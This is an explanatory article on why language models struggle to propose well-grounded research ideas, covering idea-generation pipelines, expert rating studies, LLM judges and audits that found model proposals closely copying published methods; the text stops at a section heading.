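# Why language models struggle to generate well-grounded research ideas

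## How language models are made to propose research, and the two bottlenecks

Researchers now use large language models to propose new studies as well as to write up finished ones. A model can list proposals on almost any academic topic within seconds, but many of them rest on false claims, repeat published work or describe experiments that nobody could run. Researchers who build idea-generating systems often blame two bottlenecks. One is that the ideas are weakly connected to the facts and literature behind them. The other is that models tend to defend an idea when they should correct it.

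### What counts as a research idea

Research ideas range from a small trick that raises a program's test score to a plan that fills a doctorate. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had to choose one scope and format so that experts could compare a model's ideas with those of human researchers. Their proposal template, which draws on grant application guidelines, has a title, the problem, the reason to study it, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, a few worked examples and a fallback plan in case the method fails. A research idea in this sense includes a problem, a reason to study it, a method and usually a plan for testing the method.

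Their system wrote short versions first and expanded them later. One of the short versions, on the topic of getting language models to report how uncertain they are, looks like this in paraphrase:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting |
| Problem | When a question has several possible answers, models tend to be overconfident in a single one. |
| Existing methods | They follow one line of reasoning, or branch only a little. |
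| Motivation | In quantum mechanics a particle can be in several states at once. A model could consider several answers at once in the same way. |
| Proposed method | Instruct the model to answer as several experts who contradict each other, each with a confidence score from 0 to 100%. The distribution of the scores gives the uncertainty. |
| Experiment plan | Compare the method with standard prompting and other techniques on question-answering datasets. |

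The text has all the expected parts and reads like the summary of a real paper, but it is much harder to tell whether the idea is any good. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of AI tools for every stage of research, points out that an idea's value is only weakly visible when someone proposes it, because that value depends on experiments nobody has run yet.

### From learned patterns to a proposal

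A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers to make these predictions better. When a user asks for a research idea, the model computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The patterns it has learned include those of research papers, including how a motivation leads up to a method, what a citation looks like, and which datasets go with which problem. This procedure has no step for looking up facts, so the model can produce a reference to a nonexistent paper as fluently as a reference to a real one. Researchers call such an invented reference, or any false statement that a model presents as fact, a hallucination.

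A model's knowledge from training also stops at some date, which for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is 30 April 2026. A later paper can reach the model only through its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic compares this window to a "working memory". Context windows are now large. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a window of a million, enough for roughly a hundred scientific papers of ten thousand tokens each. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the amount of text grows.

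Most systems choose which papers go into the window by retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of papers and gives the results to the model before it answers. The usual method, similarity search, converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists, and returns the closest matches. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, contrast this with searches that follow explicit links between concepts, methods and papers in a network called a knowledge graph. They argue that similarity search is good at finding closely related topics, but that discoveries often come from connecting distant subjects. Both kinds of retrieval reduce hallucination, but Kong and colleagues note that retrieval does not guarantee that the sources are correct or that the model represents them faithfully.

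An LLM judge is a language model that scores or ranks ideas in place of a human expert. Judges are cheap and fast, but their scores depend heavily on what they compare an idea with. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* shows this by using two separate instructions for judging novelty.

In this 2026 paper, one instruction tells the judge to score an idea from 1 to 5 against the papers given to the model that proposed it, and the other tells it to search the web for related work first. An idea that looks new compared with ten papers can already exist in the wider literature. Judges also tend to be too generous. Kong and colleagues report a pervasive "optimism bias" in two recent tests of how well models assess ideas.

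### The usual system, step by step

The simplest way to get a research idea from a language model is to ask for one. According to *MIRAI* (2026), most existing approaches give a model a topic or a few papers and request new directions. *Ideation Arena* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which gives the model the role of a principal researcher at a leading computer science laboratory, supplies a set of papers, and requests a concrete new method that improves on or combines their techniques. The prompt rules out surveys and proposals that consist mainly of a new dataset.

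Fuller systems add steps around this request, starting with a literature search. In Si and colleagues' system, the model writes its own queries to Semantic Scholar, an online index of academic papers. It can search by keyword, look up a particular paper or fetch a paper's reference list, and it bases each query on the results so far. The model then scores the papers it has found and keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next step.

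Next the system generates candidates, often far more than anyone could use, because only a small fraction are expected to be good. Many are near copies of each other, so a program measures the similarity between every pair and discards duplicates above a threshold set by judgement. The nearest neighbour of the quantum idea above was another candidate with the title "Quantum Superposition Prompting". The two counted as different ideas because their similarity was 0.77, just under the cut-off of 0.8.

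The model expands the surviving candidates into full proposals by adding datasets, baselines and technical detail, all of which can introduce new errors. Each proposal is then criticized and revised. Some systems have the model review its own proposal, and others use a second model as the critic. In *SciDER* (2026), judges rank batches of ideas on novelty, feasibility, impact and specificity. The system rewrites strong ideas to improve their weakest dimension, combines pairs of them, and repeats the process with the best results.

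Si and colleagues ranked the finished proposals with a tournament. They had found that models were bad at predicting a paper's review score directly but better at guessing which of two papers a conference had accepted, so they had a model compare proposals in pairs and gave each winner a point.

Systems check proposals against existing papers in several ways. A model can compare a proposal with the closest papers it finds and reject the proposal if any of them is equivalent. The biology system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) first splits a research question into the intervention, its target, the measured outcome and the organism, then searches for combinations of synonyms to find earlier studies that used different words. *LigBench* (2026) adds 0.7 times a similarity-based score, which is lower when the proposal is more similar to retrieved papers, to 0.3 times the judge's own estimate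 of novelty. A measure like this probably has trouble recognizing an old idea described in new vocabulary.

The order of the steps varies, and many systems leave some out. Weak grounding harms the literature search, the generation and expansion of ideas, and the final check, where a missed paper makes an old idea look new. Confirmation bias affects criticism and revision, especially when the same model writes the idea and critiques it. LLM judges are also too generous when they rank ideas, which is a related weakness, but a judge that did not write the idea has no earlier judgment of it to confirm.

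### The two bottlenecks and their rivals

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) paired these two problems in *MotivGraph-SoIQ*. The first bottleneck they identify is that idea generation lacks "a robust theoretical or factual grounding". They argue that a model's learned knowledge is probabilistic, unstable and dependent on what its training text happened to contain, so the connections it draws between problems and methods are unreliable. Supplying papers only partly helps, because limited context windows keep a model from processing an extensive literature and forming deep connections within it.

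The second bottleneck Lei and colleagues identify is confirmation bias, the psychological term for favouring information that supports what one already believes. Human researchers have mentors who challenge their assumptions and bring up counterexamples. Lei and colleagues say that a model reviewing its own idea can fix superficial problems but tends to miss fundamental ones, such as a wrong assumption. Their system addresses the first bottleneck with a knowledge graph of problems, challenges and solutions from published papers. It addresses the second with another model that acts as a mentor and only asks questions. In their own tests, the system scored higher than rival systems.

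Wang and Luan (2026), in *PARNESS*, instead argue that the context window is the fundamental limit on ideation. In their account, no window holds all the literature that a researcher brings to a question spanning two fields, models tend to lose track of material in the middle of a long text, and the papers that do fit are badly chosen for making distant connections. They also object that existing systems start every run from nothing, without the notes and failed attempts that a human researcher accumulates. Their list of five structural problems does not include a model's defence of its own ideas.

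The volume of literature lends their argument some support. For their knowledge graph, Lei and colleagues collected 8,625 papers that three machine learning conferences accepted in 2024. At ten thousand tokens each, those papers would fill a million-token window more than eighty times. But no researcher reads all of them either, and selecting the right papers may matter more than having a larger window.

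Other researchers describe the problem differently. Si and colleagues point to unreliable self-evaluation and a lack of diversity, as their model kept producing the same ideas. Shahhosseini and colleagues warn that retrieval can push ideas towards well-covered topics. They also cite evidence that models stick to what they have learned when a retrieved text contradicts it, and they too call this confirmation bias. If that is right, the two bottlenecks overlap, and better literature will not help a model that disregards it. The two bottlenecks are best treated as one group's diagnosis, presented by researchers who had a remedy to propose, rather than as a settled finding.

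### What a grounded link looks like

Lei and colleagues explain grounding with an example about ants. Ant colonies find good paths to food using trails of a chemical called pheromone. Engineers need to route data through wireless sensor networks, which are large groups of small battery-powered devices that pass measurements along to a base station. A researcher who knows both facts has a reason to try an ant-inspired method on the routing problem.

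The parallel extends to the details. *Routing in Wireless Sensor Networks Using an Ant Colony Optimization (ACO) Router Chip* (Okdem and Karaboga, 2009) treats each packet of data as an ant. Each connection between two devices has a number τ that represents pheromone. A device passes a packet to a neighbour with a probability proportional to τ^α · η^β, where η is higher for neighbours with more energy left, and α and β set the weight of the two factors. When the packet arrives, an acknowledgement returns along the same path and adds 1/J to τ on each connection, where J is the number of devices the packet visited. Short paths therefore collect more pheromone and attract more traffic. After each round, every τ shrinks by a fixed fraction, as real pheromone evaporates, which limits this feedback. The energy term comes from the engineering problem, since a sensor with an empty battery is useless.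 In simulations with 10 to 100 devices, the method left the network with up to 10 percent more energy than an earlier ant-based method did.

A reader can check each claim in an idea like this, from the behaviour of the ants to the result of the simulation. The quantum idea also borrows from a distant field, but its method uses nothing from quantum mechanics. The procedure is just to ask for several conflicting answers, with a confidence score for each.

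The ant example's one weakness as a model for new research is its age. *AntNet* (Di Caro and Dorigo, 2011), which first appeared in 1998, applied the principle to communications networks and cited studies of real ants from 1989 and 1992. If a language model proposed ant-inspired routing today, the idea would be well grounded but not new.

### Four ways an idea fails

An idea can be false or unsupported. It may cite a paper that does not exist, misstate a result, or assume something about a dataset or method that nobody has shown. This is the most direct failure of grounding and in principle the easiest to detect, because someone can look up the claim.

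An idea can be shallow even if all its statements are true. Its method may have no specific connection to the problem, or may merely combine two familiar techniques without a reason to expect the combination to help. Shallowness is a matter of judgement, and the quantum idea could reasonably be called shallow.

An idea may also have been published already. On Si and colleagues' review form, ideas with many existing equivalents get the lowest scores, and ideas that differ from earlier work, but not by enough for a new paper, get a middle score. These scores depend on how well the reviewer searched for earlier work.

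Finally, an idea can be infeasible, which depends on who would carry it out. Si and colleagues asked whether a typical doctoral student in computer science could complete the project in one to two months, with plenty of access to commercial models but little computing hardware of their own. Lei and colleagues give an example from their own system, a proposal to measure how secure AI agents are against attack. The plan was to remove an agent's components one at a time and record how its security changes. But the components often depend on each other so closely that removing one may stop the whole agent from working, leaving nothing to measure. The system had both the knowledge graph and the mentor. Lei and colleagues attribute the failure to missing domain expertise and research experience, which doesn't clearly fit either bottleneck.

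### The kinds of evidence

Different kinds of study detect different failures. Expert ratings show whether ideas look new and workable to specialists before anyone has tried them. Audits trace individual claims, references and methods to their sources, so they can show how often ideas are false or copied. Comparisons with published work test whether models choose the kinds of problems and methods that researchers choose. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), for instance, identified four to eight earlier studies behind each of a set of published papers, then gave models the titles and abstracts of those studies to see what they would propose from a starting point similar to the researchers'.

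Researchers can only find out whether a promising idea works by testing it. The results don't explain why an idea is weak, which takes controlled experiments that change only the literature a model receives or only the critic that evaluates its ideas. Reports from scientists and companies that use these systems address the more practical question of whether the ideas are useful after people select, correct and test them.

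## What scientists say when they rate the ideas

Until someone carries out an idea, its best judge is probably a researcher who knows the field. In 2024, Si and colleagues ran the first head-to-head comparison of ideas from expert researchers and from a language model system. In two larger surveys, one from earlier in 2024 and one from 2026, scientists in other fields gave their views on models' ideas, and the results were more modest.

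### A blind comparison in one field

Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers $300 each to write one research idea. Most were doctoral students, and all worked in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language. They had ten days, spent 5.5 hours on average, and competed for $1,000 bonuses for the five best-rated ideas. A panel of 79 reviewers, including 24 of the writers, then scored the ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Nobody reviewed their own idea.

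All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results. These projects need little computing hardware, so other researchers could carry them out later. Each writer picked one of seven topics (bias, coding, safety, multilingual performance, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty), and the system supplied an idea on the same topic. Matching the topics kept reviewers' preferences for certain subjects from skewing the comparison.

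The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each topic, it collected up to 120 papers, and the model wrote about 4,000 short candidate ideas. The prompt included the titles and abstracts of ten papers, drawn at random from those the system had scored highest, along with the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. Still, only about 5% of the candidates, or 200 per topic, remained after duplicates were removed, and each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas than the last.

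The tournament that ranked the full proposals ran for five rounds and paired proposals with similar running totals. Si and colleagues tested this method on 1,200 submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The ten papers the model ranked highest had an average review score of 6.42, compared with 4.69 for the ten it ranked lowest.

The reviewers saw 49 human ideas, 49 ideas from the top of the model's ranking, and 49 that the paper's first author had picked by hand from the model's output. Only 17 ideas appeared in both of the model's sets, so the author's view of which proposals were best differed from the model's ranking. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten human ideas from the model's. However, the model's proposals were longer, averaging about 1,190 words, compared with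 900 for the human ones. If that difference remained after the rewriting, it may have made the model's ideas look more developed.

The 298 reviews gave these average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Criterion | Human ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
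| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The novelty difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. It remains significant whether each review, each idea or each reviewer counts as one data point. The lead in excitement is less secure, because it is not significant for the ideas the model ranked itself when each idea counts as one data point. Only the hand-picked ideas had significantly higher overall scores than the human ones, and only in some analyses.

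The feasibility gap of 0.27 points is not significant in any of the analyses. Si and colleagues describe the model's ideas as slightly weaker on feasibility in the abstract, but they acknowledge that the study was too small to settle this. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reviewers find the model's ideas more novel, but leaves open whether they find them less feasible.

The human ideas were also fairly ordinary. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on before. Their best ideas might well have scored higher.

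### What the reviewers complained about

The written comments show more clearly what was wrong with individual proposals. Many proposals were vague where the method needed to be specific. One included a step called "Constellation Formation" that required a weighted sum, and a reviewer asked how to compute it. Another relied on CLIP, a model that links images to text, without explaining how CLIP would connect to the language model.

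Other proposals misused datasets. One treated a collection of plain statements as a set of questions and answers. Another was meant to show the benefit of considering several perspectives, but its test questions seem to have a single correct answer. Reviewers also pointed out that some proposals lacked obvious baselines, the existing methods a new one should be compared with. One reviewer suggested comparing an elaborate procedure with simply asking the model to recall a fact or two before answering.

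Some proposals relied on assumptions that are probably false, such as that a model can mostly recognize its own hallucinations. Others would have been too expensive. One was to further train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, which would take many specialized chips, even though the prompt included an instruction to consider feasibility. Reviewers also objected that there was no clear reason some methods would work.

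The dataset errors and false assumptions look like failures of grounding, since checking the dataset or the literature could have caught them. The vagueness is harder to classify. Si and colleagues used a model to group the comments and then checked the groups by hand, but they don't report how often each complaint occurred, so we can't tell from the list which weakness matters most.

Reviewers said the human ideas were closer to existing research and practical constraints, and often less original. One human proposal resembled a known technique in which a model writes a program to solve a problem, but added a step where the model decides whether to use code. One reviewer predicted that a human idea would not be groundbreaking, "but it will probably work."

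### What a reviewer has to guess

These reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review and had no experimental results, so their scores for expected effectiveness are forecasts. To measure agreement, Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, used one half to identify the best and worst quarter of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for reviews of finished papers at ICLR in 2024. Disagreement on this scale doesn't rule out a real difference between averages over hundreds of reviews, but it makes the score of any single idea unreliable.

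In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to argue that a method was not new. Nobody knows how many close matches reviewers missed, though other researchers later found copied material among the study's published examples. Missed matches inflate novelty scores, a particular concern when the ideas come from a model trained on far more papers than any reviewer has read.

Reviewers also seemed to care little about whether an idea was feasible. Their overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). An idea could therefore score well despite serious practical problems, which is one reason the later study, in which researchers carried out the ideas, is so useful.

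### Which ideas interest research group leaders

Most of these reviewers were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in one young branch of computer science. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, instead surveyed research group leaders, who decide what a laboratory works on. They invited 267 leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organization, and 110 took part. All but six worked at natural science institutes.

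Their system, SciMuse, proposes joint projects for two researchers. It includes a knowledge graph of 123,128 scientific concepts, which links two concepts if they appear together in the title or abstract of any of 58 million papers. For each suggestion, OpenAI's GPT-4 received up to seven recent paper titles from each researcher and instructions to propose a "creative and surprising scientific project." The model also had to criticize and revise its candidates over several rounds before giving a final answer.

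Each leader received 48 suggestions that paired them with an unnamed colleague. The model wrote a third of these from the paper titles alone, a third from the titles and a random pair of concepts, and a third from the titles and a pair that the graph predicted would lead to highly cited work. The leaders rated how interesting each suggestion was from 1 to 5.

The leaders were not very impressed, and their 4,451 ratings averaged 2.40 out of 5. The most common rating was 1, given to 37% of the ideas. About a quarter (24.9%) received a 4 or 5, including 394 that received a 5. Gu and Krenn interpret interest as a sign that an idea deserves further thought. A leader could find a project interesting but consider it impractical or not intend to pursue it.

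Whether a quarter is a good result depends on how people would do at the same task. In a smaller comparison, Gu and Krenn asked seven experienced doctoral students to write ideas from the same kind of information, with ten minutes per idea and no internet access. Six leaders in fields related to physics rated these ideas alongside ones from GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model, without knowing the source of each. They gave a 4 or 5 to 29% of the students' ideas, 25% of GPT-4's and 33% of GPT-5.2's. With so few ideas and raters, these differences could easily be due to chance.

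Ten minutes is very little time to think of a research project, so the comparison does not show that the models match a scientist who has thought about a problem for months. But it suggests that the low ratings in the main survey are partly a result of the task, because human writers also struggled to interest a group leader in collaborating with a stranger from a possibly distant field.

The knowledge graph did not help. Suggestions from the high-citation pairs averaged 2.35, those from random pairs 2.45, and those from titles alone 2.41. We can learn little from this about factual grounding, because a pair of concepts contains no findings or evidence. But it is evidence against the hope that a system can make ideas more interesting just by picking promising combinations of topics. Leaders tended to give lower ratings to ideas that started from heavily connected concepts, and to projects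 with colleagues whose work was further from their own. Gu and Krenn cannot tell whether the leaders disliked interdisciplinary projects as such or preferred ideas closer to their own research.

### Hypotheses from the scientists' own papers

A much larger survey avoids uninformed reviewers by turning to scientists who recently wrote papers themselves. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers that researchers post before or without journal review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the question behind each paper and some factual background, but not the paper's answer. A filter then removed cases where the text gave the answer away. In one example, the background describes conflicting reports that gut bacteria lengthen, shorten or have no effect on the lives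 of fruit flies, and the question is what explains the conflict.

Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses. These are only one part of a research idea, because they predict an answer but include no method or experiment plan. Each author received five hypotheses about their own question and rated each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it. Of about 112,000 scientists invited, 6,749 took part. After Bao and colleagues removed incomplete and careless responses, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained. The 6% response rate is low, but respondents resembled non-respondents in age, productivity, citations and earlier work with AI.

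Average ratings were in the middle of the scale in every field. Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, though by small margins, and were the least willing to pursue the hypotheses. Medical researchers were the most willing, about 8% above social scientists.

Bao and colleagues suspect that the social sciences are harder for models because several competing theories can explain the same event, so there is no standard answer to reproduce. They found little support for two other explanations. One was that models see too little social science in training, but a sample of training text represented its vocabulary better than that of biology or chemistry. The other was that models merely repeat common sense about human behaviour. In that case, social scientists should have rated the hypotheses as obvious but likely to be true, but they rated them as less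 likely to be true. Social scientists may also simply be harsher raters, which the survey cannot rule out.

To find out what makes scientists want to pursue a hypothesis, Bao and colleagues compared the ratings each scientist gave to different hypotheses, so that differences in raters' generosity wouldn't affect the results. An extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue the hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even among hypotheses with equal ratings.

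Probability mattered more in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments there are expensive. The earlier reviewers' overall scores, by contrast, depended mostly on novelty and excitement. But the two groups answered different questions. Scientists who are considering whether to pursue a risky idea have to think about the months it might waste, which reviewers can ignore when they rate someone else's proposal.

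Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the hypotheses, although both groups rated the hypotheses similarly on novelty, feasibility and probability. In social science, the most cited scientists rated their willingness about half a point lower than the least cited did, but in other fields the gap was small, at roughly a tenth of a point or less.

Everyone in this survey knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so the reluctance of senior scientists may be a reaction to the source. The raters had also already finished a paper on the question, which made them unusually well informed but gave them a favourite answer and perhaps data that contradicted the alternatives. And since they did not rate any human hypotheses, we cannot tell from their ratings whether the models did better or worse than a colleague would have.

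### Models rarely predict that nothing will happen

Bao and colleagues could still compare the content of the models' hypotheses with the authors' own. They looked for null hypotheses, in which the researcher actually predicts that an expected effect, relationship or difference is absent. They did not count the default assumptions that statisticians also call null hypotheses, which researchers hope to reject.

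One social science paper asked how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party over about six months. Its hypothesis was that these feelings would not change, because they come from stable identities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted that seeing more opposing views would reduce hostility. OpenAI's o3 predicted less hostility among weak partisans and more among strong ones. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but neither model raised the possibility that the feeds might make no difference.

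Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of the papers. Every model did so significantly less often, and nearly all did so in fewer than 0.4% of cases. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors did predict no effect, none of the 26 models proposed a null hypothesis. Neither longer background texts nor a system that could search the web closed the gap.

The difference is less than one percentage point, but it matters because predictions of no effect mark the limits of a theory. A scientist who never considers that an effect might be absent can waste years looking for it. Bao and colleagues think the cause may be the published literature, where positive results are far more common than null ones. They also considered another possible cause, the later stage of training that teaches models to follow instructions and please users. In two of three model families, versions with this training produced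 far fewer null hypotheses than versions without it, but in the third they produced slightly more.

Two features of the comparison may exaggerate the gap. The prompt asked the models for "publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, and null results are hard to publish. The researchers wrote their papers after doing the research, so some of their null predictions may have started as preliminary or even final results, which no model could have known.

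The pattern resembles the second bottleneck because models seem to avoid negative answers in both. But a model could be bad at predicting that an effect is absent and still be good at finding faults in an idea it has already proposed, or the reverse.

Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of this tendency in 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that stated no null expectation or finding had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and rose afterwards. The timing fits the idea that AI is pushing researchers towards positive claims, but it is weak evidence because the analysis does not identify who used AI or what they used it for.

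### Newer models repeat each other less

The system that produced 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000 used a 2024 model. Bao and colleagues tested 19 models of that general type and seven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They used the kind of numerical text comparison used to detect duplicates to locate each hypothesis relative to the question it answers, then measured how widely each model's hypotheses spread.

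The ordinary models' hypotheses covered a narrow range, and different models produced very similar ones. Reasoning models covered a significantly wider range, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in range between them and the human authors. The result held across several measures of range.

This is encouraging, but it does not directly overturn Si and colleagues' finding that ideas lacked diversity. They asked one model for thousands of ideas on the same topic. In the newer study, each model answered thousands of different questions once each, giving only as many hypotheses as the authors had stated. A reasoning model could give varied answers to different questions and still run out of ideas when asked the same question 4,000 times.

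### Where LLM judges and experts disagree

Bao and colleagues also had three LLMs from 2025 rate the ideas, using the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' did not exceed 0.35 on any criterion. The best of the three was an OpenAI system that searches the web before it answers.

The judges gave nearly everything a fairly good score, while scientists were willing to give a weak hypothesis a low one. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use the extremes of the scale made little difference. They did better when they had to choose between two hypotheses, agreeing with the scientist in 53 to 61% of cases, but their choices changed when the same question was worded differently.

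These numbers should be read with caution because experts disagree too. Usually only one scientist rated each hypothesis, so nobody knows how closely a second would have agreed. In the 2024 experiment, the best LLM judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, not far below the 56.1% agreement among the reviewers themselves. An inaccurate judge can still be useful. Gu and Krenn had GPT-4o rank their suggestions by repeatedly comparing pairs, and about 46% of its top five were ideas that leaders had rated 4 or 5, compared with about 24% expected from random picks.

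Model judges may also favour ideas from other models. Bao and colleagues had two judges rate the novelty of models' hypotheses and the authors' own on a nine-point scale. Both scored the models' hypotheses higher, one by 7.30 to 6.20 and the other by 6.67 to 4.36. Bao and colleagues treat this as a bias, and they may be right. But the blind human reviewers in 2024 also found a model's ideas more novel, though by a smaller margin, and the new survey has no expert ratings of the authors' hypotheses to settle the question.

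Training on expert ratings helps models judge research ideas. Bao and colleagues used their survey to train a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. It was right about novelty 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time, though that is a different task. A model trained this way learns what scientists currently like, which may not turn out to be true or important.

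### Why novelty and feasibility pull apart

In the 2024 experiment, reviewers who found an idea novel were about as likely as others to find it feasible (the correlation across individual ideas was −0.07). The larger survey suggests a mild conflict between novelty and feasibility. When Bao and colleagues trained a model only on novelty ratings, it picked the more feasible of two hypotheses 41 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

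Familiarity probably explains part of this. An idea close to earlier work is less new, but it can reuse that work's datasets, equipment and methods, and a reviewer can easily imagine the experiment. In the survey, hypotheses that resembled the author's own got higher ratings for feasibility and probability and lower ratings for novelty. Familiarity would affect ratings of human ideas as much as a model's, which fits the reviewers' comments that the human proposals in 2024 were practical but incremental.

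Missing detail may have a similar effect. A vague method can look original because it does not closely match any particular paper, and it gives reviewers no clear way to carry it out. If this happened, some of the novelty that reviewers saw in the model's proposals would disappear once someone worked out the details. An idea might turn out to be an existing method under a new name, or to have no workable method at all.

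The human writers may also have chosen ideas that were sure to work, because they had only a few days to think of one and knew from experience how projects fail. A model has no such experience and will generate an expensive experiment as readily as a cheap one.

If more novel ideas are just somewhat less feasible, a model that proposes unusual ideas is still useful, because researchers can select the practical ones. If the ideas seem novel because they are vague or because the reviewers did not know of similar papers, researchers have much less to select from. The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, but a thorough search for the closest earlier work can at least show how much of the novelty is real.

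## Checking the ideas against existing papers: copying, false claims and invented references

A reviewer who spends half an hour on an idea will miss some of the earlier work on it, so the novelty scores from 2024 needed a slower check. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked experts to judge only how closely each idea matched published work, not whether it was exciting or practical.

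### Thirteen experts search for copying

The 13 experts worked at five universities and two industrial laboratories, according to the slides for Pruthi's later talk, *Detecting AI Slop in Research and Beyond*. They examined 50 documents that language models had written. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of these with Si and colleagues' system. Four more were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were sample papers from The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that also runs experiments and writes up the results.

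Experts could choose three of five proposals, so that they read the ones closest to their own specialty, and they often spent more than an hour on a single proposal. Their instructions were to presume plagiarism and look for the source. They scored what they found on a five-point scale:

| Score | How the proposed method relates to earlier work |
|---|---|
| 5 | It corresponds one-to-one to the method in one or two earlier papers. |
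| 4 | Much of it is a mixture of methods from two or three earlier papers. |
| 3 | It is fairly similar to existing methods but does not correspond exactly to a few particular papers. |
| 2 | It bears only a slight resemblance to existing work. |
| 1 | It is completely new. |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, then asked the researchers whose papers had apparently been copied whether they agreed. These researchers confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had copied or heavily borrowed their method. Including the unconfirmed cases raises the figure to 36%. The copied documents did not credit their sources. In the published version of the paper, Gupta and Pruthi add that another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work and that only a small fraction were completely original.

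"Plagiarism" usually implies that someone knew the source. The experts could only measure how closely an idea resembled an existing paper, and the resemblance might come from a paper the model saw in training, from one the system retrieved, or from coincidence. One peer reviewer of the study suspected that it came from the retrieved papers. Gupta and Pruthi replied that the system's prompt tells the model not to copy or build on those papers. However, a model might not follow that instruction.

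### An old method under a new name

The paper's case study is "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of the example proposals from the 2024 experiment. It is a method for estimating how sure a language model is of an answer. Gupta and Pruthi traced it to *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun on the same problem.

Both methods rely on the fact that a model tends to repeat an answer it knows. If five attempts at a question about Australia's capital produce "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" once, the model is probably fairly sure. Five different cities would suggest a guess. The two methods turn this into a number in nearly the same way:

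| Step | Published paper | Model's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample several answers to the same question. | Generate several chains of reasoning for the same question. |
| 2 | Measure how similar each pair of answers is. | Measure how well each pair of chains agrees, or "resonates". |
| 3 | Record the results in a "weighted adjacency matrix". | Record the results in a "resonance graph". |
| 4 | Calculate uncertainty from how strongly the answers connect. | Calculate uncertainty from how strongly the chains connect. |

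A weighted adjacency matrix is a grid of numbers giving the strength of the link between each pair of points in a network. It is a standard way to store a graph like the one in the proposal, so the two terms describe the same object. The proposal compares whole chains of reasoning, while the paper compares answers, but this is a small change to an existing method. One of the 2024 reviewers had looked for related work and still thought the graph was new.

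### Why the automatic check let copies through

Si and colleagues' system compares each proposal with similar papers, one at a time, and discards it if any of them is equivalent. This check removed only about 1% of proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi ran an experiment that suggests why. They had GPT-4o write proposals that deliberately copied published papers, so they knew each proposal's source, and then tested whether automatic detectors could recognize the copying. The detectors included Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, which searches scientific papers to answer questions. The main obstacle was finding the source paper. New vocabulary makes this harder, since a search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to return a paper about adjacency matrices.

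Comparing a proposal with one paper at a time can also miss copying. A proposal with a score of 4 takes its parts from two or three papers, so it may not be equivalent to any one of them.

Stricter automatic rules give almost the opposite result. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) count an idea as new only if its text similarity to each of the ten most relevant papers is below 0.5. Only 7% of the ideas from Si and colleagues' method and 13% of those from Chen and Zhang's own system passed. A threshold this low probably also rejects ideas that merely share a topic with a paper. Because one check rejects 1% of ideas and another rejects 93%, neither is a good substitute for an expert who reads both the idea and the existing paper.

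### What changes when experts expect copying

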